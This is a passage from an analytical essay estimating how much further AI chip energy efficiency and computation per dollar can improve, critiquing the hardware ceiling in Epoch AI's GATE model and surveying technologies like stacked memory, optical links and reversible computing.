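| Jalapeño, 4-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 250× |

Jalapeño does nearly 14 times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers as the H100 does with 16-bit ones, but it is no closer to the limit by this measure. Nearly all of the difference comes from using shorter numbers. When both chips use 8-bit numbers, Jalapeño is 1.7 times as efficient as the H100.

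Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that GPUs' energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 210-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

### Checking *GATE*'s ceiling

Epoch AI used the estimate from Ho and colleagues to set the maximum hardware efficiency in *GATE*. It assumed that electricity would fall from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. It then spread the resulting computation over ten years, the assumed life of the hardware:

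5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar ÷ 10 years ≈ 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar

(The exact product is 1.8 × 10²³, which Epoch AI rounded down.) The model starts at 10¹⁸, so hardware can improve 100,000-fold.

This range mixes number formats. The starting value is based on an H100's 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the ceiling is for 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI mentions the 16-bit limit of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule but doesn't use it. With that limit, the ceiling would be about 10²², so *GATE* overstates the room for improvement by about a factor of ten.

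| Assumptions | Ceiling, FLOP per year per dollar | Room above the starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, 1 cent per kWh (*GATE*'s default) | 10²³ | 100,000× |
| 16-bit, 1 cent per kWh | 10²² | 10,000× |
| 16-bit, 10 cents per kWh | 10²¹ | 1,000× |

The result is similar with 4-bit numbers throughout. Rubin's two dies together do 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At Morgan Stanley's estimated price of $55,000 per GPU, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per year per dollar, or 1/5,000 of *GATE*'s ceiling.

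Counting the move to 4-bit numbers as hardware progress would not justify the mismatch in *GATE*, because the newest chips have already made that move and can't get the same gain from it again. Correcting the ceiling changes the early years only slightly, since each tenfold improvement would slow growth by a quarter of its original rate instead of a fifth. Users can also set the ceiling anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

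Another factor of ten in the room for improvement depends on cheap electricity, not on chips. The ceiling also excludes the cost of chips, buildings, cooling and power systems. In the breakdown of a gigawatt data centre based on Bernstein's figures, buildings, cooling and power systems together cost about three times as much per year as electricity.

At present, a chip costs far more than the electricity it uses. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If H100s were free, a dollar would buy about 11 times as much computation. Any further gain would have to come from cheaper electricity or more FLOP per joule.

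### From 2 orders of magnitude to 6

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in the Forethought research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, write that chip technology could still improve by about 2 orders of magnitude within the current type of hardware, an estimate they take from Ho and colleagues. They put the possible improvement at about 6 orders of magnitude if chips approach the Landauer limit.

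The second figure starts from about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it must erase at least 8. The estimate assumes 10 erasures per FLOP to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's level of about 10¹³.

Ten erasures is very few for an ordinary circuit, since even a simple 8-bit multiplier contains about 320 gates. If each gate erased one bit per multiplication, the room for improvement would shrink to about 5 orders of magnitude, and the extra energy needed for reliability would reduce it by another one or two. An improvement of nearly 6 orders of magnitude would require far better transistors and circuits that erase almost none of their intermediate results. Davidson and colleagues call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its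 conclusions.

Both figures are about energy, so they don't directly limit how cheaply a chip can be made. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay about intelligence explosions pointed out that chip cost is a tighter constraint than energy today, so cheaper manufacturing might add a few more orders of magnitude to computing per dollar. That gain would also have to come mostly from factories.

### How much design could reach alone

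Forethought's figures include gains from factory research, so they are too high for AI that only designs chips. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of the designers' share of the gains. The term that chip designers control most is N, the number of switches per FLOP. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do in one clock cycle, and Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of them, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800, so the overhead is about tenfold.

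If designers could remove all of that overhead, and if it used energy in proportion to its transistors, arithmetic would become ten times as efficient. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many of those transistors are idle at any moment and, by Dally's figures, handling instructions uses only 11 percent as much energy as the arithmetic. But the calculation leaves out savings from moving less data. Dally, who includes those savings, also forecasts a further tenfold gain.

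On these figures, design could supply roughly 1 of the 2 orders of magnitude of improvement left for conventional chips. Most of the remaining factor of 20 to 25 would have to come from smaller transistors, better wire materials and lower voltages. A tenfold gain would take about nine years at the historical rate for GPUs. If AI doubled that rate through design alone, the tenfold gain from design would be used up in about four and a half years.

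Designers could get some of the energy savings from lower voltage on today's processes. Some studies found that a multiplier is most efficient at 0.2 volts. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut the energy for charging wires by a factor of 12, but the circuit would run much more slowly, so a buyer would need more silicon for the same speed. The change would raise FLOP per joule but could lower FLOP per dollar.

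### Technologies outside the estimate

Ho and colleagues exclude optical links, analogue circuits, reversible logic and computing inside memory from their limit. These technologies could exceed the limit or reduce the data movement that the limit leaves out. Most of them require new manufacturing as well as new designs.

| Technology | How it could save energy | New manufacturing needed? |
|---|---|---|
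| Memory stacked on the processor | Shorter wires | Yes, for bonding and cooling |
| Computing inside memory | Less data to move | Yes, memory makers must add logic |
| Optical links | Little extra energy for longer distances | Yes, for light sources and detectors |
| Analogue computing | Fewer switches per operation | Not always |
| Reversible computing | Reuses energy instead of releasing it as heat | Not always, but circuits need a new design |

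**Stacked memory.** Karfakis and colleagues simulated 726 versions of an A100-sized chip with memory stacked directly on top. Heat is harder to remove from a stack, so they limited each version to 250 watts instead of the A100's 400. With the A100's transistor technology, the best version generated text 1.85 times as fast as the A100 but trained a model only 1.17 times as fast. The best design for generating text had no shared cache, because the stacked memory used so little energy. Stacking would therefore give chip architects new choices to explore, but only once factories can make the stack.

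Redesigning HBM itself would be a smaller change. *RPU* (2026) models a version that uses 1.45 pJ per bit instead of 3.44, mostly by shortening the path through the stack. This version would hold much less data and cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte.

**Computing inside memory.** *Sangam* (2025) describes a design that puts arithmetic units beside the memory cells. For a small language model, its estimated energy use was about a tenth of an H100's in nearly all the cases tested. The exception was a batch of requests with long prompts and short answers, where the chip does more arithmetic for each weight it reads. Even in this design, reading the memory used most of the energy.

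**Optical links.** An optical link doesn't have to charge the length of a wire, so distance adds little to its energy use. But a chip has to convert electrical signals to light and back, so optical links suit connections between chips better than very short ones. Karfakis and colleagues give a figure of about 8 pJ per bit for electrical links between GPUs.

**Analogue computing.** The Z1 chip uses random thermal motion to draw samples, which takes a digital chip many operations. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) reports that updating one of the chip's random bits uses 0.007 pJ. Reading or writing the bit uses roughly 1,000 times as much, so the bit has to update about 1,000 times between reads before the updates use as much energy as the read.

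**Reversible computing.** A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it. It can also recover most of the energy stored as charge in its wires and transistors, which an ordinary circuit turns into heat. Ho and colleagues think this is possible with CMOS but very hard, because signals must arrive at closely matched times. AI could help design such circuits, but they save energy by switching slowly, so they would need more silicon for the same speed.
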